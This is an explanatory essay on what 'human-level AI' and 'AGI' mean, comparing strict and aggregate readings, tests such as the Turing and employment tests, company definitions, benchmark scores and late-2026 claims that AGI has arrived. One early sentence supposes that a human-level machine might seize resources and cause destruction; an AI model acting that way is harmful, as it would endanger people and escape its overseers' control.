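AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, defines human-level AI as AI that can do approximately everything a human can do. It notes that people who use the term don't usually care whether the machine looks human. They commonly require it to have economically valuable skills, but sometimes they mean only a narrower set, such as the ability to do AI research. Requiring a machine to replace people in every job would be too strict, because a few customers might always insist on human waiters, for example, and that would make little difference to anything else.

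It is also unclear how good a machine's work must be to count as human-level. Suppose machines gave slightly worse haircuts than people do, but so cheaply that they put every hairdresser out of work. These machines would not qualify if human-level AI has to cut hair as well as people do. But it can't be enough for buyers to prefer the machine's product, because many ordinary machines already meet that standard.

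The choice of tasks also depends on what people want to know. *A Definition of AGI* covers core mental abilities and leaves out physical skills and specialized job knowledge, so it describes its subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite two proposals that focus on the economy. Nils Nilsson's "employment test" measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The AI executive Mustafa Suleyman and his co-author Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months, which very few people could do.

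Tools complicate any test. Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate an AI system together with its built-in tools, because the underlying model is hard to separate from them. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. A history test also doesn't show how much a system remembers if the system can search the internet. They say the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools as the AI. With a calculator, people would no longer fail Yampolskiy's multiplication problem.

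"Human-level" can mean either that a machine can do what a person does at any price, or that it can do so as cheaply as a person. AI Impacts asks whether a machine that reproduces human behavior for ten billion dollars a year should count. The price is crucial to whether such a machine will take people's jobs, but it may not matter to how people will react to it or whether it might seize resources and cause destruction.

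The two kinds of human-level AI could arrive years apart. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. If costs kept falling fourfold a year, the cost of running a machine would drop from $10 billion a year to $100,000, roughly the cost of a skilled worker, in a little over eight years. Starting from $1 million, the drop would take less than two years. AI Impacts considered a short delay plausible because few AI applications cost more than ten times as much as a person to run, but it cautioned that an early human-level machine might also be very slow.

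Majumdar concludes from gaps like these that "human-level intelligence" is only "a sociological comparison" and cannot define AGI. The phrase is incomplete by itself, but speakers can complete it. For example, they can make the definite, checkable claim that "this system outperforms the median adult on each of these ten tests, with the same tools and at the same cost."

### The strict and aggregate readings

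On the strict reading of "human-level", an AI must match people in every ability, while on the aggregate reading its strengths can offset its weaknesses. Suppose a test covers five abilities and a person scores 100 on each. System A scores 300, 250, 120, 90 and 40. It fails on the strict reading because two of its scores are below 100, but it seems to pass easily on the aggregate reading because its average is 160.

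But a simple average is only one way to combine the scores.

| Way of combining System A's scores | Result | At least 100? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 160 | Yes |
| Middle score (median) | 120 | Yes |
| Speed on a job that needs all five abilities | 97 | No |
| Average that gives no credit above 100 | 86 | No |
| Average with 70 percent of the weight on the fifth ability | 85 | No |
| Lowest score (strict reading) | 40 | No |

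Suppose the scores measure the system's speed, and a person takes an hour over each of the five parts of a job. System A takes 20, 24, 50, 67 and 150 minutes for the same parts. It finishes in 5 hours and 11 minutes, slightly later than the person, because it loses more time on the slowest part than it saves on the three fast ones.

A machine's scores on separate abilities don't determine how much each ability should count toward an overall score. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that for every formula that produces an overall score, there is another about equally plausible formula that gives a very different answer. Someone with a definite purpose can choose the weights sensibly. For example, an employer who needs a translator will give languages a lot of weight. But the result measures the machine's value to that employer, and another employer could reasonably weight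 the same scores differently.

A machine's price doesn't show whether it is human-level, because a machine can be worth as much as a person without having the abilities that make people interested in human-level AI. AI Impacts considered counting a machine as human-level if it was "competitive with a human", with some superhuman talents and some missing skills, but found this hard to define in a useful way. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so if price were the measure, a microscope might count as superhuman.

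The strict reading depends on how one divides up abilities, although it needs no exchange rate between them. If a tester treats System A's first, fourth and fifth abilities as one broad ability and averages their scores, the system's scores become 143, 250 and 120, and it passes the strict test without having improved at anything. At the other extreme, if a tester counts every task as a separate ability, one odd failure would disqualify a machine.

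Burnell and colleagues face this problem too. They report ten separate scores instead of a total, but they still have to combine many tests within each faculty. Memory, for instance, includes both knowing the law and remembering to do something when you get to the store. A system could be excellent at recalling the law and poor at remembering errands, yet still score above the median for memory overall.

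### Human-level and human-like

An AI can be human-level without being human-like, that is, without working or behaving as people do. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) point out in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that the two are "logically independent". A calculator is far above human level at arithmetic but does not do sums the way people do. A program that models human memory might forget in the same pattern as people but remember much less.

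*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) concludes that AGI does not have to work like a brain. Its evidence is the success of transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, which do not depend on human-like learning. Subasioglu and Subasioglu, by contrast, want to define "true intelligence" by a system's internal organization, with human cognition as the model. One of their reasons is close to Chollet's complaint that benchmark scores depend on training data. An AI may fail a test because it was not trained on the subject, just as an intelligent adult may fail an exam in a subject they have never studied.

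Testers can deal with this problem by using unfamiliar material, as ARC-AGI does, without asking whether the system is organized like a person. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that it is an empirical question whether human-like results require human-like processes, so a definition should not settle it in advance.

According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Susan Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behavior on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. She observes that chatbots would have to be "dumbed down" to qualify, even if their makers fixed their weaknesses. The strict reading of "human-level", by contrast, sets a minimum and no maximum. A machine that instantly multiplies twenty-digit numbers can therefore be human-level, but it isn't strict AGI because its speed distinguishes it from a person.

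### Human-capable AGI

Goertzel proposed the term "human-capable AGI" in 2023 because he found "human-level AGI" confusing. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, he points out that computers already far exceed people at some tasks that seem to need intelligence when people do them, such as multiplying large numbers, solving algebra equations and writing mediocre poetry. An AGI that matched people in all domains would therefore very likely be vastly superhuman in many of them, so "human-level" would be an odd description. A human-capable AGI has general intelligence and is *at least* as capable as people in every major aspect of human intelligence.

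Suppose System A's developers raised its two lowest scores to 100. It would then score 300, 250, 120, 100 and 100, an average of 174. Judged by these five abilities alone, it would be a human-capable AGI if it also had general intelligence. A system that scored 100 on every ability would also qualify, but developers are unlikely to build one because they would have to stop improving each ability exactly when it matched people.

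AI Impacts had made the same observation in 2014, writing that the first machine to match people at every skill might seem "very super-human". Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, though they keep the term "human-level". AI Impacts also warns that what people predict about human-level AI may happen before any machine technically qualifies. System A, for example, might take over the work that depends on its first two abilities even though, with its score of 40, it wouldn't qualify on the strict reading.

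Goertzel's term combines general intelligence with a human minimum. If either of these guaranteed the other, he would not have needed to require both.

### Three systems compared

Two more hypothetical systems show that neither human-level AI nor AGI guarantees the other. System B scores 60 on all five abilities and can learn a sixth that its builders did not prepare it for. System C is a set of five separate programs, one for each ability. Each program scores 110, but neither the individual programs nor the set can learn a sixth ability.

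| System | Average | Lowest score | Human-level on the strict reading? | Human-level on the aggregate reading? | General? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 40 | No | Yes, with a simple average | Unknown |
| B | 60 | 60 | No | No | Yes, to some degree |
| C | 110 | 110 | Yes | Yes | No |

System A's scores don't show whether it is general, because its developers might have trained it on exactly these five abilities. Someone would have to test it on a new kind of task to find out.

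General intelligence doesn't entail human-level performance. System B falls short of human level on both readings, and changing the weights can't help because all five of its scores are 60. But it can do several different things and learn more, so it has general intelligence to some degree, although one new ability is only modest evidence and someone with a high threshold might not call B an AGI. Apes may be a real example. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that they presumably have general intelligence "despite being bad at spelling".

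System C, by contrast, beats the person at everything on the test. But it resembles a combination of many of the best narrow AI programs, which MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) gives as an example of something that would not count as general intelligence. Such a system can't transfer what it has learned in one domain to others. Human-level performance on a set of tasks therefore doesn't entail general intelligence.

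Whether System C counts as human-level depends on whether learning is one of the abilities compared, because people can learn a sixth ability and C can't. Burnell and colleagues include learning among their ten faculties, so C would fail their test. On the strict reading, human-level AI must match people's ability to learn unfamiliar things, so it must have general intelligence, more or less by definition. C shows only that an AI can match people on a fixed list of skills without general intelligence.

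The aggregate reading is easier to satisfy. If learning counted as a sixth ability and System C scored 0 on it, C's average would fall to 92, below the human level. But a similar set of programs that scored 130 on the other five abilities would average 108 and still pass, even though it couldn't learn anything.

### Bostrom's position and the practical reply

Nick Bostrom holds that a machine can match or exceed human performance without general intelligence. This is clearly true in single domains such as chess. His other examples, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, are calculators and bat sonar.

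Bostrom's broader definitions also concern performance. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* he defines superintelligence by results in practically every field and leaves its implementation open. For their survey, Müller and Bostrom deliberately avoided both the term "artificial general intelligence" and the idea of a general human level, and asked about machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. A huge collection of specialized programs could meet that standard, but it would less easily meet the definition of superintelligence, which includes "general wisdom".

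However, Bostrom does not seem to expect specialized programs to replace people entirely. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage also quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, he associates full replacement with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". This fits with a common reply to the argument from System C. The reply is that in practice only a general learner could do everything people do.

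One reason is that ordinary work combines many abilities. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* article gives the example of translation. To translate as well as a person, a machine has to read and write both languages, follow the author's argument, know the subject and reproduce what the author meant. A thousand specialized programs could form 499,500 pairs, and many jobs need more than two abilities at once. Developers could not prepare for every combination, so something would have to coordinate the programs in situations nobody had planned for. A coordinator that did this well would already be fairly general.

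System C would also need new programs as people invented new tools and occupations. If human programmers wrote them, people would be supplying the generality that C lacks. If one of C's own programs could write them, C as a whole could learn new abilities and would no longer be a counterexample.

These are strong reasons to doubt that a fixed set of programs could do everything people do, but they are weaker when the standard is lower. A machine that only has to do most existing jobs can skip the most varied ones. People have also been wrong about which tasks need general intelligence. Chess once seemed to be a pinnacle of human intellect, but a narrow program mastered it. Translation supports the reply better, since today's language models can translate and do many other things, but their success does not prove that a narrow system could never have done it.

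Even if the reply is right, it is a claim about engineering, not about what the words mean. Animals with hearts generally have kidneys too, but "has a heart" does not mean "has kidneys". And if every machine that could do all human work had to be a general learner, it would not follow that every general learner could do all human work. A general learner like System B could still be worse than people at all of it.

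## AGI as a system: which machines would count

General intelligence comes in degrees, so anyone who calls a machine an AGI needs a threshold. They also have to decide what counts as part of the machine, because a language model might fail a test on its own but pass it with a notebook, a web browser and a thousand copies of itself. Most definitions of AGI include some kind of threshold, but few specify which system has to reach it.

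### Early practical tests

Before companies had their own definitions, researchers proposed particular feats that would show a machine was an AGI. In 2013 MIRI listed four, starting with the one that seemed easiest:

- Turing test: in a version based on the Loebner Prize, a program has to convince half the judges that it is human in a 30-minute conversation that includes sound and pictures.
- Coffee test: a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar American house. The idea came from Steve Wozniak's 2007 prediction that nobody would ever build such a robot.
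- Robot student test: a robot has to enroll at a university, take classes as people do and get a degree.
- Employment test: AI programs have to be capable of fully automating economically important jobs. Nils Nilsson, who proposed the test, did not require anyone to actually automate the jobs, because many of them may disappear anyway, as the making of buggy whips did.

The Turing test measures how human-like a machine's conversation is. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, far more often than they took the real people for human, according to an article by Erika Johnson for the university. That test was easier than the Loebner version because it used only text.

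The coffee test requires a machine to cope with an unfamiliar house, but it covers only one job. A company could pass it by collecting enormous amounts of data about American kitchens. Similarly, MIRI notes that a researcher in the 1960s might have expected only an AGI to be able to drive a car through traffic, but Google's driverless car relied on shortcuts such as extremely precise maps of nearly every road. The robot student test is harder to pass with shortcuts because a degree involves many courses and a lot of new material. It tests both generality and human-level performance, at the level of a student.

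The employment test measures human-level performance, and a huge set of special-purpose programs could pass it. Nilsson did not want researchers to build such a set. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes an article in which he called for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do.

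Adams and colleagues turned this idea into a requirement that an AGI be able to take on new tasks without reprogramming. Their example is IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but would have needed significant reprogramming to work in insurance. They compare this to giving a person brain surgery before every new kind of task. The requirement tests generality and does not mention human performance, although their overall goal was human-level AI.

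MIRI leaned toward the employment test but admitted it was a bit unfair, since probably nobody could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs. In a more recent proposal with a lower bar, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, according to the AGI Society. Requiring variety makes it harder for a specialized system to pass, but developers can still prepare for any ten tasks they know in advance.

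### Company definitions

OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to be "highly autonomous" as well as better than people at most economically valuable work. *Pathways to AGI* compares this with two other companies' descriptions. Google DeepMind requires AGI to be at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft says AGI is often seen as the point where AI can match people at all tasks. Only Microsoft's description rules out an AGI that is worse than people at some tasks. All three use people as the standard, and none explicitly requires a machine to handle tasks that are new to it.

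OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the AI evaluation expert Rebecca Johnson finds this description too vague to measure. She also objects to the charter's definition, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

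Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a more precise economic threshold for what he prefers to call "transformative AI". An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. AI becomes transformative when it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

Weighting by money makes a large difference. In an economy of 70 carers who earn $30,000 a year and 30 programmers who earn $150,000, a machine that can only program could do 30 percent of the jobs, but those jobs would account for 68 percent of the pay. The machine would therefore pass Mann's threshold despite being narrow. If competition from the machine then cut programmers' pay to $50,000, programming would account for only 42 percent of the pay, and the machine would no longer pass even though it was as good at programming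 as before.

Some contracts have tied AGI to a company's profits. *A Definition of AGI* points out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Economic definitions are useful to people who want to know how AI will affect jobs, but they are a poor measure of how general a machine is.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) has several thresholds instead of one. It rates a system's performance on a six-level scale and separately classifies the system as narrow or general.

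| Level | Performance required | A narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Work done by people through a computer |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | Better than 90 percent of skilled adults | Spelling and grammar checkers | None |
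| 4. Virtuoso | Better than 99 percent of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system has to handle a wide range of nonphysical tasks, including learning new skills. The framework therefore tests both generality and human-level performance, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other. The "Competent" level is closest to what most people mean by AGI. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) notes that no deployed system had reached that level when the framework came out.

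A general system has to meet a level's standard on most tasks, so its rating can hide very uneven abilities. A system that is superhuman at 49 of 100 tasks but no better than an unskilled person at the other 51 is still only an "Emerging" AGI. If it improves to match the median skilled person on two more tasks, it becomes "Competent".

The rating also depends on which tasks are tested, and the framework doesn't list them. Scientific American points out that it doesn't specify how many tasks a general system has to handle, or how to establish the human skill levels for comparison. Meredith Ringel Morris, the framework's lead author, described the choice of tasks as an active area of research.

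Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, is meant to fill these gaps with its ten faculties and its sample of adults. *Gubernaut* (2026), which applies the framework to a piece of software, notes that the AI's developers must not have seen the tests. Many of the necessary tests did not exist yet, so Google DeepMind announced the framework together with a public competition to create them.

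### The ten-ability score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, gives a machine a score from 0 to 100 percent. A machine that reaches 100 percent matches a well-educated adult and counts as an AGI. The test covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points. They come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis.

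| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
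| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address somebody mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

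More than half of the 30-point improvement came from reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning. Another ten points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Neither model could store new long-term memories, so users had to explain the same things again in every conversation.

The equal weights are meant to reward breadth, but *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable. The choice of weights matters a great deal for a profile as uneven as GPT-5's. GPT-5 would score 100 percent if only reading, writing and mathematics counted, and 0 if only long-term memory storage did. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a system that scored 90 percent could still be badly impaired if it had no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

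A system earns no extra points for exceeding the standard in one ability, so superhuman mathematics does not offset a poor memory. The 100 percent threshold therefore uses the strict reading of "human-level". It is stricter than the definition suggests, because a perfect score requires mastery of everything on the test, and most well-educated adults would probably fall short somewhere.

The score mainly measures human-level performance. Only two of the ten abilities, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage, focus on solving unfamiliar problems or retaining new information. In principle, a machine that could do neither might still score 80 percent.

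In August 2026, the project's website still listed no model later than GPT-5. Later models' results are hard to translate into points. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a proof of a famous theorem would add no points. GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 is evidence of better on-the-spot reasoning, but GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points for that, so full marks would raise the total only to 60 percent. Any larger improvement would have to come from memory, perception, speed or the one missing point for general knowledge.

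### Famous proofs and freelance jobs

In late 2026, AI systems were doing some of the hardest intellectual work. In September, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026).

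The same companies' models often failed at ordinary paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra, the model that led Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang to say that AGI had arrived, scored about 21 percent.

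A mathematical proof is evidence of a very high level of ability in one domain, which a chess program can also have. The Remote Labor Index covers more varied work, but its single percentage combines generality with level of ability. Suppose there are ten kinds of project, with the same number of each. One agent completes every project of four kinds and none of the others, while another completes 40 percent of each kind. Their scores are the same, but the second agent is more general. An agent can also do most of a project well and get no credit because the result is slightly worse than the professional's.

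The human standard is also higher than it looks, because each project compares the agent with somebody who does that kind of work for a living. An animator, for example, would probably do badly at architecture, so a single freelancer who tried every project might score well below 41 percent. AI is not yet as good as a whole population of specialists on this index, but it could still be at least as general as a person.

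The table applies the thresholds to the evidence from late 2026.

| Threshold | What it tests | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, in text | Human-like conversation | GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 |
| Coffee test | Coping with unfamiliar houses, on one job | A language model can't take it without a robot |
| Robot student test | Both generality and human level | A language model can't take it without a robot |
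| Employment test | Human level | 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, the closest measure here |
| OpenAI's charter | Human level, with weaknesses allowed | The same 41.3 percent, which is less than "most" and covers only remote work |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | Both | Depends on the list of tasks |
| Ten-ability score of 100 percent | Mainly human level, on the strict reading | GPT-5 scored 57 percent; no later score on the project's website in August 2026 |

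Whether present systems are AGIs therefore depends on the threshold. The best models easily meet the old LessWrong Wiki's definition, which requires only intelligent behavior across many domains. They probably do not meet OpenAI's definition yet, though a score that rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year could soon pass 50 percent. Even then, the evidence would not cover work that requires a body.

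### The case that AGI already exists

The argument that AGI has arrived is older than GPT-6. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the language models of the time had achieved generality, and that better performance would follow. They compared the models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was far slower than modern ones. People now regard ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run many kinds of program.

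Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more detailed case in a 2026 article in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They begin with what general intelligence does not require. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either. It doesn't require a human-like mind, and it doesn't require superhuman ability. Nor does it require a body that can move, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. (Hawking would have failed the coffee test.)

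They then sorted the evidence into three tiers, as Erika Johnson explains. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and argued that this was enough, because people can count as intelligent without making revolutionary discoveries. The proofs of late 2026 are arguably evidence for the third tier as well.

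Chen and his co-authors also reply to the complaint that language models make things up. They argue that people have false memories and biased judgment too, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. This answers anyone who treats every error as disqualifying, but it is weaker if the models' errors are much more frequent than people's or of a different kind.

The argument supports generality better than human-level performance. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the article, objects that it moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many readers associate with superintelligence or science-fiction robots. The post adds that human-level intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the title's question is yes in one sense and no in another. This criticism of the title is fair, but Chen could accept it and still maintain that the models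 are general.

In a more hostile reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and his co-authors of changing the definition of AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that this meaning remained broadly stable for years. But Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition was closer to human-level AI, and the field's founders never agreed on a single definition.

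Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that success on benchmarks is weak evidence of intelligence. Developers can train models on questions much like those in the test. In medical studies, some models gave correct answers even when key information was missing, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. These problems are good reasons to use new tests and vary the questions. They are weaker objections to success on ARC-AGI-3, which was designed to be unfamiliar, or to a proof nobody had found before.

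Their deeper objection is that very different processes can produce the same behavior. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people, and the birds could then do it with new photographs. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people in general. But psychologists can find the pigeons' limits by giving them other tasks, without looking inside their brains. So the example supports testing a wider range of behavior, and does not show that behavior is the wrong kind of evidence.

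The objection also conflicts with the definition they chose. They cite Legg and Hutter's measure as a standard that current models fail, but that measure depends only on the rewards an agent earns, not on how it thinks.

One of their experiments found that people and language models differ in behavior as well as in process. Both rated the reliability of news sources, and they often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings anyway. An assistant that cannot tell when it lacks evidence will make mistakes in many domains, so this weakness affects how reliably general it is.

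Unreliability on easy tasks is the best argument against the claim that AGI exists. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. On the metric of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, a system that solves hard problems but fails easy ones is less general than one that reliably solves everything up to a modest difficulty. By that standard, today's models might be less general than a child despite being far more capable. However, if difficulty were measured by what machines find hard, the child's performance might look erratic.

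Some of the other evidence in the reply now looks weak. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, and that the mathematical problems they had solved were often obscure ones that could be solved by a quick search through existing techniques. That description does not plausibly fit Navier–Stokes, which had a million-dollar prize and which leading mathematicians had worked on for decades. They also cited an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Even if that proves right, it could be because companies are slow to reorganize, and it would be weak evidence about how general the models are.

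In a third reply, *AI and the human mind*, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. We don't fully know how human minds work, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting text. Vannacci thinks text prediction is enough to explain what the models do, so he sees no need to credit them with intelligence. To credit a system with intelligence, he would require evidence that its known mechanism cannot fully explain its behavior.

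This requirement would make intelligence depend on our ignorance. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it predicts the next line of a correct proof. Bergen, a co-author of the Nature article, says researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

Wang regards claims that AGI has been achieved as "only personal opinions" while there is no consensus on how to evaluate it. That is true of a bare announcement such as Huang's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has similarly called the term AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". But anyone can check a claim that a particular machine meets a stated threshold, even if they would have chosen a different one.

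### One model, a team or a collection of services

With modern AI, it is often unclear which system an AGI threshold applies to. "GPT-6 Astra" can mean a trained neural network, or that network together with software that lets it search the web, run programs and save notes. It can also mean many copies working on the same problem. These systems have different ranges of abilities and call for different comparisons with people.

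| What is tested | What it includes | A fair human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The trained network alone | A person without notes or tools |
| An agent | A model with tools and stored notes | A person with a computer and a notebook |
| A team | Many agents that divide up the work | An organization with similar resources |
| A collection of services | Different systems, each with its own job | A whole industry or economy |

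Stored notes alone can change how a machine is judged, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The ten-ability score has the same problem. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, but a system that saved each day's conversations and searched them the next morning could answer many of the questions in that part of the test.

*A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions". It argues that feeding a model ever longer records takes a lot of computation and doesn't work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience, and that searching a database is no substitute for learning. These may be real limits on what the system can do, in which case a test should reveal them. If the system passes anyway, it's hard to see why its method should disqualify it, since people also rely on written notes. The tester still has to decide whether the notes count as part of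 the system, which can change its score by up to ten points.

Testers can also assess something smaller than a whole model. *Gubernaut* describes a controller that developers attach to a language model to regulate its behavior, and uses Google DeepMind's ten faculties to assess what the controller changes. It claims measured effects on two faculties and behavioral evidence for a third. Several others, including reasoning and problem solving, come from the language model. It would be a mistake to call the controller an AGI because the whole system can reason, and people make a similar mistake when they credit a model with everything its tools can do.

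The opposite problem arises with teams. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. If they all worked the whole time, that is 880,000 hours, or about a hundred years of uninterrupted work. The result shows what the team could do. A single agent working alone for a hundred years might have found the proof, or it might have got stuck in the first week.

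Human organizations also have abilities that their individual members lack. A university can design a particle accelerator that none of its members could design alone. If the 10,000 agents count as one machine, the fair comparison is with a large research institute, and matching a single person would be a very low bar. If each agent counts as a separate machine, we need to know what each one contributed.

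Combining the achievements of unrelated systems is an even easier mistake to make. The statement "AI can prove theorems, predict the shapes of proteins and drive cars" may be true even if no single machine can do two of these things. The AGI Society objected to crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof for this reason. Someone who claims that a machine is an AGI should name the machine and use the same one for every test.

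A collection of systems could be general as a whole even if no single system in it can do everything. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes such a collection, which he calls "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and delivers a result within a limited time. Some services develop new services, so the collection can extend its range when a new kind of task comes up. Drexler argued that AI could reach and surpass human abilities in this way without anyone building a single, all-purpose agent.

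Drexler's collection differs from System C, the set of five programs that could not learn a sixth ability, because it includes services that develop other services. These services give it a way to deal with unfamiliar tasks, so it has general intelligence.

The collection is less clearly *an* AGI. If a thousand companies own the services and nobody coordinates them, calling the collection one machine is like calling the economy one worker. General intelligence would then exist without any system that most people would recognize as an AGI, and someone who examined the services one by one might never find it.

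Developers now use the same language model for translation, programming and mathematics instead of building a separate service for each. But companies increasingly deploy these models in groups, with specialized tools and separate roles, so much of what AI can do depends on how people combine the models and tools. Such a system can meet a threshold for AGI that none of its parts meets alone.

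## What forecasts of AGI and human-level AI are forecasting

A forecast assigns a date, or a probability for each date, to an event. A forecast of AGI therefore has to be about a system crossing a threshold, not about the property or the research field. In most published forecasts, the threshold is human performance. Forecasters ask when machines will do people's work as well as people do, and rarely ask when a machine will be able to learn a certain range of unfamiliar things.

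*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, calls AGI "a family of related concepts" and describes eight of them. They range from a machine that can do most economically valuable work to AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The review also distinguishes three events that people often confuse. First somebody builds a system with the capability, then companies put it to wide use, and then its effects become measurable in productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. The delay can be long. American manufacturing as a whole became more productive only two to four decades after factories began adopting electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100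 million users within two months, but a company can give its staff a chatbot without changing how the company works.

### The early surveys

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, describe a survey of 21 participants at the 2009 AGI conference. They asked when AI would reach four milestones:

- passing the Turing test
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil
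- doing Nobel-quality science
- exceeding human intelligence

The participants agreed that the superhuman milestone would not come before the others, but they disagreed about the order of the other three. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that passes as human has to hide its mental superiority. Another pointed out that a program might pass a third-grade exam through advances in language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that most of the experts expected human-level AI in the coming decades, a summary that treats the four milestones as one event.

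According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median participant gave AI a 10 percent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. GPT-4.5 passed a text version in 2025, but the participants may have had a different test in mind. When some participants asked what "Turing test" meant, the organizers told them to think of an hour's conversation rather than five minutes.

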